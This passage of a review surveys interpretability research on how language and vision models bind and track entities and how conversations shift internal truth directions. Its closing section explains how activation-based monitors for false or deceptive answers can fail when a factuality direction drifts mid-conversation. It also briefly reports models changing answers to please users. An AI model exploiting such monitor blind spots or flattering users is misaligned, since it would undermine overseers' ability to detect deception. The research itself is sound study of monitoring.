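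Tags from one task also work in another. When the researchers erased the tags in texts about three people and their countries, accuracy fell to about chance (33%). Inserting tags from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, and inserting tags from one about fruit raised it to 80%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task. A tag therefore carries little or no information about the individual it marks. The first person in a text gets much the same tag whoever she is, and a square can get much the same tag too.

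Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. However, their texts had only two or three pairs. In one question-answering task, the model also used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

### Looking back for the answer

Tags don't explain how the model gets from the question to the answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this path in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories about two characters who can't see each other's actions. In one, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

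The model keeps track of entities with a mechanism called a *lookback*. It stores a piece of information, the *payload*, at one token along with an *address*. When a later token has a *pointer* that matches the address, attention retrieves the payload.

The numbers on these tickets are *ordering IDs*, which record whether a character, container or drink was the first or second of its kind to appear. To answer a question about Carla, the model uses two lookbacks in a row.

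| Layers | What the model's states contain |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The ordering IDs of the characters and containers, at their names |
| 33–38 | The IDs of the matching character and container, next to the drink's own ID, at each drink |
| 34–52 | The ID of the right drink, at the end of the prompt |
| 52–56 | Attention uses that ID to fetch the drink's name |

The third row is surprising because it implies that for many layers the model has found "the second drink" but not "coffee". Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying the state at the end of another story, where the answer was "tea", into Bob and Carla's story, where the answer was "coffee". When they copied a state from after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied one from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied state must have represented something like "the first drink",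 because the right drink came first in the other story and beer came first in Bob and Carla's.

The researchers suggest that models learn lookbacks because they can't predict what a text will be used for. After a sentence saying that Carla poured coffee, the question could be about her, the container or the drink. Leaving the information where it is, with an address for retrieving it later, takes less work than preparing an answer to every possible question.

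If the story says one character can observe the other, the model apparently uses a third lookback to add the observed character's actions to the observer's beliefs. Because each story had only two characters, the team couldn't establish exactly what this lookback retrieves. Each experiment used 80 stories from a fixed template, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how the model succeeds in simple cases.

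### Position, name and direct pointer

A model can tell two people apart by their order in the text, but order becomes less useful as a list grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) identified three ways a model can answer "Who loves pie?" after reading about Pete and Ann.

The *positional* mechanism finds that pie is in the second clause and returns the person named there. The *lexical* mechanism uses the word "pie" to look for whatever the text links to it. The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to Ann that an earlier step retrieved.

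A transformer needs the last of these, though it sounds circular, because attention only reaches backwards. The state at "Ann" is complete before the model reads "pie", so nothing stored at "Ann" can match the word "pie". The reverse question, "What does Ann love?", is easier because the state at "pie" can include Ann's name, and the lexical mechanism can find it directly.

To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired texts like these.

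| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the state at the end of the second text, from a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it into the model's run on the original text. If the state encodes "second clause", the output should be "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the output should be "ale", and if it is a pointer to pie, the output should be "pie". If the state has no influence, the output would still be "tea".

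With lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism accounted for nearly all of Gemma-2-2B's answers at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% of those in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right position, so the model still had approximate information about position. The other two mechanisms are more exact. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item in a clause, and on the lexical mechanism when it was the last.

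A state that points to pie is hard to distinguish from one that already contains the answer "pie". The researchers therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which does not occur in the original. Inserting the state no longer made the model give the second text's answer, as expected if the state was a pointer, since the original had no "cod" to point to. A state from the next layer did make the model answer "cod", so the state at that layer already contained the word.

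The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The team tested all nine on two tasks, and two of them on all ten. They then described the mixture with a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w(pos) · N(i; p, σ²) + w(lex) · [i = l] + w(ref) · [i = r]

The three mechanisms select clauses p, l and r. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore adds weight to the clauses around p as well as to p itself, while the other two add weight only to the clauses they select. The weights for l and r also depend on their positions in the list.

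Once fitted to data from Gemma-2-2B, the formula agreed 95% with the model on cases left out of the fitting. This figure is the average similarity between the formula's probabilities and the model's across many texts, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts. The earlier view, that models use position alone, scored 44%, which is worse than the 50% for treating all clauses as equally likely. Much of that failure comes from its assumption that the model picks exactly the right clause. When the bell curve replaced this assumption, position alone scored between 69% and 84%, depending on which item the question asked for.

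The team also inserted up to 500 tokens of unrelated filler between clauses. The lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler in total, the model had almost no positional information about clauses in the first half of the list, except the first.

### One token for two people

Each clause about Pete or Ann is only three words long. A longer story describes one character over several sentences before introducing the next, and a model may have to compare the two. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied whether a model's state at a single token can represent two characters at once.

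Qwen3-32B processed 10,000 prompts, each containing four-sentence descriptions of eight characters. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or curiosity, without naming it. At each full stop, a probe had to use the model's internal state to identify the trait of every character described so far.

An ordinary probe would look for "patient" in one direction, wherever it was reading. Bogdan and Lindsey's *multi-slot probe* has several classifiers, or slots, which can each look in different directions. For each character, a small additional component assigns a weight α(k) to slot k at each token, and the probe's prediction is

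p = softmax(α(1)z(1) + α(2)z(2) + …)

where z(k) lists slot k's scores for the 15 traits and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Nobody told the probe what the slots should be for. With one slot, it identified 30% of the traits, where guessing would give about 7%. A second slot raised this to 47%, and four slots reached 56%.

One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character described just before. When Bob's description followed Alice's, the probe could therefore read Bob's trait from one set of directions and Alice's from another. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's well. It did much worse for earlier characters, except the first in the list.

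The researchers then tested whether Qwen uses the information the probe finds, with simpler lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They altered the states at Bob's sentence that carry information about Alice. This changed the model's answers about who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. But it had almost no effect on its answers about whether anyone was tall or what the tall character was called. Only changes at Alice's own sentence affected those answers.

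The model therefore represents Alice's height at Bob's sentence and uses it for some purposes, but not to answer the most direct question about her. This copy of the information about Alice meets the first section's test for causal use but not its test for generality.

Most texts don't expose this limitation, because attention can still read Alice's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences that do: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model can't link Alice to what she prepares until it reaches "food", and at that same word it must also link Bob to what he consumes.

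The researchers tested open and commercial models on 400 prompts and had each one complete a sentence immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, also made frequent mistakes. A model can score 75% by registering only one of the two links at each word and guessing the other, so even that score doesn't show that it can handle both. Most models were nearly perfect when each person had a separate sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the object and can carry its own link. The difficulty therefore lay in putting two links on one word rather than in the facts themselves.

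Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Outside researchers can't examine their activations, so how they do it is unknown. They may store both links at "food", or put one of them on the following token. Either way, the limits of the open models don't necessarily apply to language models in general.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether a model reserves one slot for the user and another for itself by having the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. They found no slot that belonged permanently to either speaker. The slots for the current and the previous character appeared again. Another slot represented earlier characters that the present speaker had described, so it switched between the user's and the assistant's characters with each turn. When the user and the assistant each described themselves instead, their traits appeared in the same slots as anyone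 else's, though what the user had described persisted a little longer in later turns. The experiment followed only traits stated in the conversation, so it doesn't rule out that training gives a model some other representation of its role as assistant.

### Objects that move or disappear

Unlike Alice's height, many facts about an entity change over the course of a text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models read what is in each of seven numbered boxes, then a series of changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". At the end, they have to say what one of the boxes contains.

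The researchers conclude that CodeLlama-13B leaves information about the boxes where it first appeared in the text and gathers what it needs once the question identifies a box. If the model instead updated a record of all seven boxes after each change, as a person might, a probe at the end of the text should be able to tell which box each object is in. Such probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text, where guessing would give about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question was about reached nearly 90%, where guessing would give 50%. A model could in principle spread its record over several tokens, but the researchers also looked at the sentences describing the changes and found no updated contents there.

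Removing an object is difficult under this scheme because the earlier sentence that placed it in the box is still in the context. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the removed object with a tag that makes it less likely to appear in the answer. When they erased the tag at the word "jar", the model listed the jar again. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect. The tag therefore seems to mean that the jar is gone, without specifying that it is gone from Box 2. The model still answered correctly in the original test because every object was unique.

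The researchers predicted that the tag would cause mistakes in three other situations, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box it was never in | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

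The two-pill case is the most relevant to concepts of individuals. The pills are different objects that share a word, and a model that represented each one separately should not lose track of the pill in Box 3 when the text removes the pill from Box 0. Erasing the tag at the best layer made the missing pill reappear in almost three quarters of these failures, so the tag caused most of them. The larger model made fewer mistakes in every situation and almost none with the peach, where the order of events matters.

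### Objects in images

An image model faces a similar problem. A vision transformer divides a picture into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. If the picture shows two deer that were not in the training data, the model has to work out which patches belong to which deer.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. For patch states x and y, it computes roughly

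score = xᵀWy + b

then converts the score into a probability. This multiplies the two states together, as attention does when it compares a query with a key. In the large version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, the probe was right 90.2% of the time. Always answering "different" would give 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The signal was also clear in CLIP (82.9%) but weak in MAE (76.3%), a model that learns by filling in missing parts of images. Whether a model binds patches into objects therefore depends on how it was trained, and not just on its being a transformer.

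Li and colleagues assume, as Feng and Steinhardt did for text, that a state is the sum of a feature part and a binding part. Removing the binding signal from DINOv2 made it worse at other visual tasks, which suggests that the model uses the signal. A probe that relied only on the kind of object did worse than the one that compared patches directly, so the signal contains more than whether two patches show the same kind of object, such as a deer.

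It may not contain much more, though. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, found that the signal fades with distance even within a single object. In one set of photographs, the probability that the probe assigned two patches of an object to the same object fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. A curve of the form

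P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

fitted the decline well, where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and c is what remains at long range. Nearby patches look alike, so some decline is unsurprising.

Singal argues that the remaining part depends more on the kind of object than on the individual. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds, about twice the gap that simple similarity between patches would produce. Two deer side by side are therefore hard for an image model to tell apart, as two pills are for a language model. Even when the probe succeeds, it shows only that two patches belong to the same object in one picture. It would not identify the same deer in another photograph, whereas the person neurons in CLIP respond to one politician across many images.

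### Concepts of individuals or temporary pointers

A binding tag depends on the order in which people appear in a text, so it isn't a concept of Ann, which would stay the same across texts and differ from the concepts of other people. Ann gets one tag when she is mentioned first and another when she is mentioned second, and the first person in any other story gets much the same tag as Ann does when she is first. The model's state at her name also contains what the weights supply for "Ann", but that applies to anyone called Ann. Only the two together identify her, and the combination lasts only as long as the context.

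McCoy and colleagues describe such combinations more generally. They approximate a network's representation of a structured input by pairing each element, or *filler*, with a *role*:

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, so "cats" as subject has a different representation from "cats" as object. Replacing the real representations in seven language models with ones built this way changed the models' behaviour little. The formula also worked for pairs it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This suggests that the models reuse stable fillers and roles, and form each pairing when it is needed. The experiments covered arithmetic, logic, code and grammar rather than characters in stories, but an ordering ID could be a role of this kind, with Ann's name as its filler.

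Within a single text, a pointer can still serve one function of a concept, which is to link mentions of the same entity. In the experiments by Prakash and colleagues, the model gave Carla an ordering ID earlier in the story, and her name in the question led back to the same ID. But both mentions used her name. It would be stronger evidence of a concept if "the woman who poured the coffee" also led to that ID.

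A harder test would be a story about two women called Ann, a baker and a pilot, with facts about each scattered over several pages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues never repeated a name within a text, so their lexical mechanism never had to distinguish two people with the same name. If every mention of the pilot led to one tag, and the model could use that tag to retrieve everything the story says about her, it would have a temporary concept of an individual. If it only found the sentences that best matched the words of each question, it would have pointers to passages but no single representation of her. The evidence so far fits the second description better, at least for open models that answer without writing out their reasoning. These models gather the contents of a box when the question arrives, and the tag that removes one pill can also remove the other.

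## Can context change what an internal representation stands for?

The test of constancy, whether a state keeps its meaning as the text grows, is hardest to pass when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training, as in a long story where Obama is the narrator's dog. Two kinds of experiment come close to this case. Some researchers arranged familiar words in a structure that existed only in the text, and found that the model's internal states for those words rearranged to match it. Others tracked what a model represents as true through long conversations, and found that it could reverse. Either result could mean that context rewrites concepts, but both also have less dramatic explanations.

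### Familiar words on an arbitrary map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 common words at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk then moved between neighbouring words, going up, down, left or right. The model was given only the resulting sequence of words, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and had to predict the next one. Any neighbour of the last word counted as correct. The words' positions were unrelated to their meanings, so the model could learn the layout only from the text. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, and further tests used two other Llama models and two Gemma 2 models.

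For each word, the researchers averaged the model's states over the word's occurrences among the last 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. After 1,400 words, the plot for layer 26 of 32 looked like the grid. In a second test, they arranged the names of fruit and vegetables in a ring. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still fairly close together, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

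To measure the match, the team used a quantity called *Dirichlet energy*:

E = Σ A(i,j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average state for word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the states of neighbouring words become more alike. It would also fall to zero if every word had the same state, but the plots show that the states differ.

The model's accuracy, measured as the total probability it gave to valid neighbours, rose slowly at first and then much faster. The energy was lowest shortly before the fast rise, and larger grids needed more text before that rise began. Park and colleagues conclude that the model infers the map's structure and reorganises its representations to match, which then allows it to predict well.

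The original meanings remained, however. Llama normally represents the days of the week in a circle from Monday to Sunday. When the researchers put the days on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual circle stayed in the two strongest directions of the plot, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough text, the model still predicted the scrambled neighbours well. If names behave the same way, the story about the dog would add something to the state for "Obama" while leaving much of the information about the president in place.

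### Pairs of words instead of a map

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B but argues that the model needs no map. An *induction circuit* combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" once came after "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a random walk are neighbours, so this rule always gives a valid answer.

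With all its heads working, the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered this to about 40%, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 30%. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

Park and colleagues compared the model's accuracy curve with the one simple recall would produce if the model succeeded as soon as it had seen a word once or twice. The curves did not match. But this comparison assumes perfect recall, and a circuit that retrieves pairs unreliably at first could produce a different curve.

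The same heads could also explain the plot. Previous-token heads mix a little of each word's state into the state of the next word. Over many occurrences, the average state for "apple" comes to contain some of "bird" and "house", its neighbours on the grid, and theirs some of "apple". Arditi tested this with 16 random vectors. Adding the average of its neighbours to each vector, just once, produced a grid. In the model itself, the grid remained without the induction heads but broke up without the previous-token heads.

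On this account, the state for "apple" has picked up traces of the words around it rather than a new meaning. Arditi acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text but the grid appears only after many words. He also points to 2025 work by Itay Yona and colleagues, in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning in a way that affected the output.

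A small replication suggests that the grid is more than a side effect. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, the blogger jackransome removed the three directions that best captured the grid from Llama's states. The probability assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions changed almost nothing. However, the experiment used only one arrangement of words and ten walks, and the result also fits a version of Arditi's account in which the mixed-in information about neighbours helps the model predict them.

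### Whether the model can use the new arrangement

If a model has given "apple" a new meaning, it should be able to use that meaning for tasks other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, which all formed the same kind of maps.

The models reliably predicted valid neighbours when the walk was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, although their internal maps were just as good.

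In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down". If "car" was two squares above "sun", the model had to answer "sun" when given "car". The best scores were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid. Some models scored above 75% on that grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The map was also less clear at the words in the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert".

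Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay on a line but failed on the grids. These were the newest models tested, and both date from 2025.

The rearranged states therefore generalise poorly. A text can move the state for "apple" a long way in late layers, which helps predict the next word, but the open models can hardly use this change to answer a new question about the same map. The change falls far short of replacing one concept with another.

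### A direction for factual answers

Random walks are unlike what people normally give a language model. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in ordinary dialogue. The Google DeepMind team worked mainly with the version of Gemma 3 27B trained to follow instructions.

The researchers wrote yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded its internal state at the answer word. They then used logistic regression to find the direction that best separated factual answers from non-factual ones. Because they supplied both answers, they could see how the model represented an answer it would not have given.

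If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q along this direction, the *margin* for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, other answer)]

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that they score lower. The table gives invented scores for two questions whose factual answer the researchers classify as "No".

| Question | Stage | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Difference |
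|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | Before the conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Do you have feelings? | Before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Do you experience qualia? | After the conversation | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Do you have feelings? | After the conversation | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Qualia are subjective experiences, such as what it is like to see red. The margin is 5 before the conversation and −2 after it, even though the answers to the second question are still ranked correctly. Lowering every score by the same amount would not change the margin, which is useful because one of the real conversations did lower all the scores somewhat.

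### Opposite day

In the first test, a very short conversation, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two examples follow, with scripted replies in which the model says that America's largest companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement, the direction separated factual from non-factual answers much less clearly. After the examples, the order of factual and non-factual answers along it reversed. The order also reversed along a direction for ethical answers, found in the same way.

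The direction probably never stood for factuality, since the model surely still had its information about the sun. In an empty prompt, the factual answer is also the answer the model should give, so a regression can't separate the two. On opposite day the two answers differ, and the direction followed the answer the model should give.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction on data that included questions asked on opposite day, still labelling the answers by the facts. A direction that only tracked the expected answer would misclassify half of this data. The new direction separated factual from non-factual answers in both settings, and the researchers used it for their main experiments.

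### Conversations that reverse the answers

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In the first, taken from earlier published research, a user talks with a model about whether it is conscious. In the second, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and ends by describing itself as a god. At each turn, the researchers inserted their test questions and measured the margin.

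The margin stayed roughly the same for general facts, but in both cases it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. This reversal appeared at the layer where factuality first became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted through the later layers. Gemma's answers changed similarly.

| Correct answers to questions about | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
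|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so the label "correct" in the third row is debatable. The chakras conversation gives clearer evidence because its claims are less open to dispute.

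Gemma had not written its side of either conversation. To check whether this mattered, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it. The margin reversed in much the same way. A model's representations can therefore change when the text attributes the claims to it, even if the model didn't produce them.

Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the scripted reply supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the margin, and one about a language model called Gemma that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more.

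The changes can also be quick. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This reversed much of the change in the margin, but not enough to make it clearly positive. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, although about 95% of the answers to those questions were still correct.

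The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day. However, it answered questions about consciousness no better than chance even with an empty prompt, so there was nothing to reverse in the longer test. The main evidence therefore comes from a handful of conversations and a single family of models.

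### Steering that depends on the conversation

To test causal effects, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token just before the answer, because the state at "Yes" or "No" comes too late to affect that answer. In an empty prompt, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, steering had much the same effect on questions about consciousness as in an empty prompt.

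The same intervention can therefore have opposite effects at different points in a text, but this doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction itself, because the two directions come from different positions. The factuality direction did not pass a test of constancy, and the researchers couldn't test whether the model uses it causally.

### A changed concept, a role or a faulty probe

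The reversals probably don't mean that the conversation changed Gemma's concepts. If its concept of truth had changed, general facts should have reversed along with claims about chakras, but they did not. A change in its concept of a chakra is harder to rule out, but the speed of the reversals counts against it. In the argument about consciousness, the representations reversed with every message, and a revised concept should be more stable than that.

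Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the reversals by role-play. On this view, which Murray Shanahan and colleagues set out in 2023, a chat model produces whatever suits the character the text has given it. During the argument, the character changes with each message, and so do the representations. When a conversation attributes strange claims to the assistant, the model plays an assistant who accepts them. In a story, the model plays only the storyteller, who holds the ordinary view of the sun.

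But other research suggests that playing a role need not change what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They scored false statements that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether. With a detailed prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, yet its truth scores for these statements changed little, falling slightly less than its scores for equally false statements that the character would have rejected.

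Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When asked whether they were sure, these models defended the character's false claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims from the same period. A more intensive method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the resulting models defended the false claims 62% of the time.

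The two studies used different probes and different questions, so their results don't directly conflict. One plausible reason their results differ is that most of the historical characters came with an instruction to be someone else, which makes the pretence explicit, as in a story. In the chakras conversation, by contrast, the assistant asserted at length the claims that the questions were about. If so, "role-play" covers at least two cases, and only one of them reverses the representation of truth.

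The remaining explanation is that the retrained probe still measured something other than factuality. Opposite day is only one way to separate the facts from the expected answer, so a direction could pass that test and still represent something like "fits what this speaker has been saying". Such a direction would produce the pattern seen in both conversations, where the margin reversed for the questions that Gemma now mostly answered wrongly and held for general facts, which it still answered correctly.

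*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take this explanation seriously. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for one kind of truth, such as scientific facts, worked well on others, such as facts about fictional worlds, but did little better than chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to please a user. The team also prompted the model to act as a dishonest person, so that true statements went against what the user expected, and labelled those true statements as lies. A probe trained on this data learned to detect what the user expected, and it ranked ordinary statements the wrong way round more often than not, scoring 0.28 where 0.5 is chance.

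Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on every one, so the narrower probes' failures didn't show that no general direction existed. A general direction could exist for Gemma's conversations too. A direction trained on many long dialogues might stay constant where the opposite-day one reversed. The model might also make little use of such a direction. When Ying and colleagues steered along a general direction, the model became slightly worse at choosing correct answers, while steering along directions for particular kinds of truth made it better.

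A changed concept has the least support of the three explanations. The other two, role-play and a misinterpreted probe, could both be true, because a direction that represents "what this character would assert" would reverse whenever the character's assertions did.

### Facts about an entity and the entity itself

All these reversals concern which answers a model represents as true, and none of the experiments measured which entity the model was representing. Suppose a long conversation leads a model to assert that Obama was born in Kenya, and the answer "Honolulu" now scores as non-factual. The model's internal representation of Obama could still be unchanged. The new claim is a false claim about Obama only if the model still uses the name to refer to him.

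The word "you" is a possible exception. With no earlier conversation, "Do you experience qualia?" is a question about a language model. After a long conversation in which the assistant has described its inner life, "you" might refer to the character it has been playing. The answer would then change because the question is about a different individual. Something like this may have happened in the chakras conversation, where Gemma also became much worse at answering questions about what kind of system it was. A change in what "you" refers to would not explain the reversal for questions about chakras themselves.

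Researchers would have to measure an entity's own state directly to test whether it is constant. They could track "Obama" in the 20 dimensions where Sakata and colleagues found that mentions of one entity group together, using a conversation that reverses every familiar claim about him. If the mentions stayed in his group while the factuality margin reversed, the model would be keeping the entity fixed and changing only what it asserts about him. The experiment with scrambled days of the week makes this outcome more likely, because the old circle remained in the strongest directions, but it tested days in a word list rather than individuals in a conversation.

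### Monitors that rely on fixed directions

Some developers hope to detect false or deceptive answers by reading a model's activations. A simple monitor would use a factuality direction fitted on short prompts and interrupt any conversation in which the model's answers score as non-factual. In the chakras conversation, it would let the false claims through and might interrupt a correct one. Testing the monitor on general facts mid-conversation would not reveal the problem, because those still score correctly. Researchers who use features from sparse autoencoders run the same risk if they assume that a feature keeps one meaning throughout a text.

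Other concepts can drift more gradually. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Each turn's direction was most similar to those of neighbouring turns, so a probe fitted at the start would fit later turns less well. The study therefore fitted one direction to all the turns together. Like the joint training by Ying and colleagues, this helps only with the kinds of conversation in the training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that probes will transfer better if they target the persona a model has adopted. That approach would suit cases where role-play causes the shift.

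A monitor could also avoid the long context by copying each claim into an empty prompt and scoring it there. Gemma answered most questions about chakras correctly in that setting, so many of the false claims should stand out. The method would fail for claims that make sense only within the conversation, such as "he moved it to the other box". It would also measure what the model represents as true without the conversation, whereas a developer looking for deception needs to know what the model represented as true when it gave the answer.
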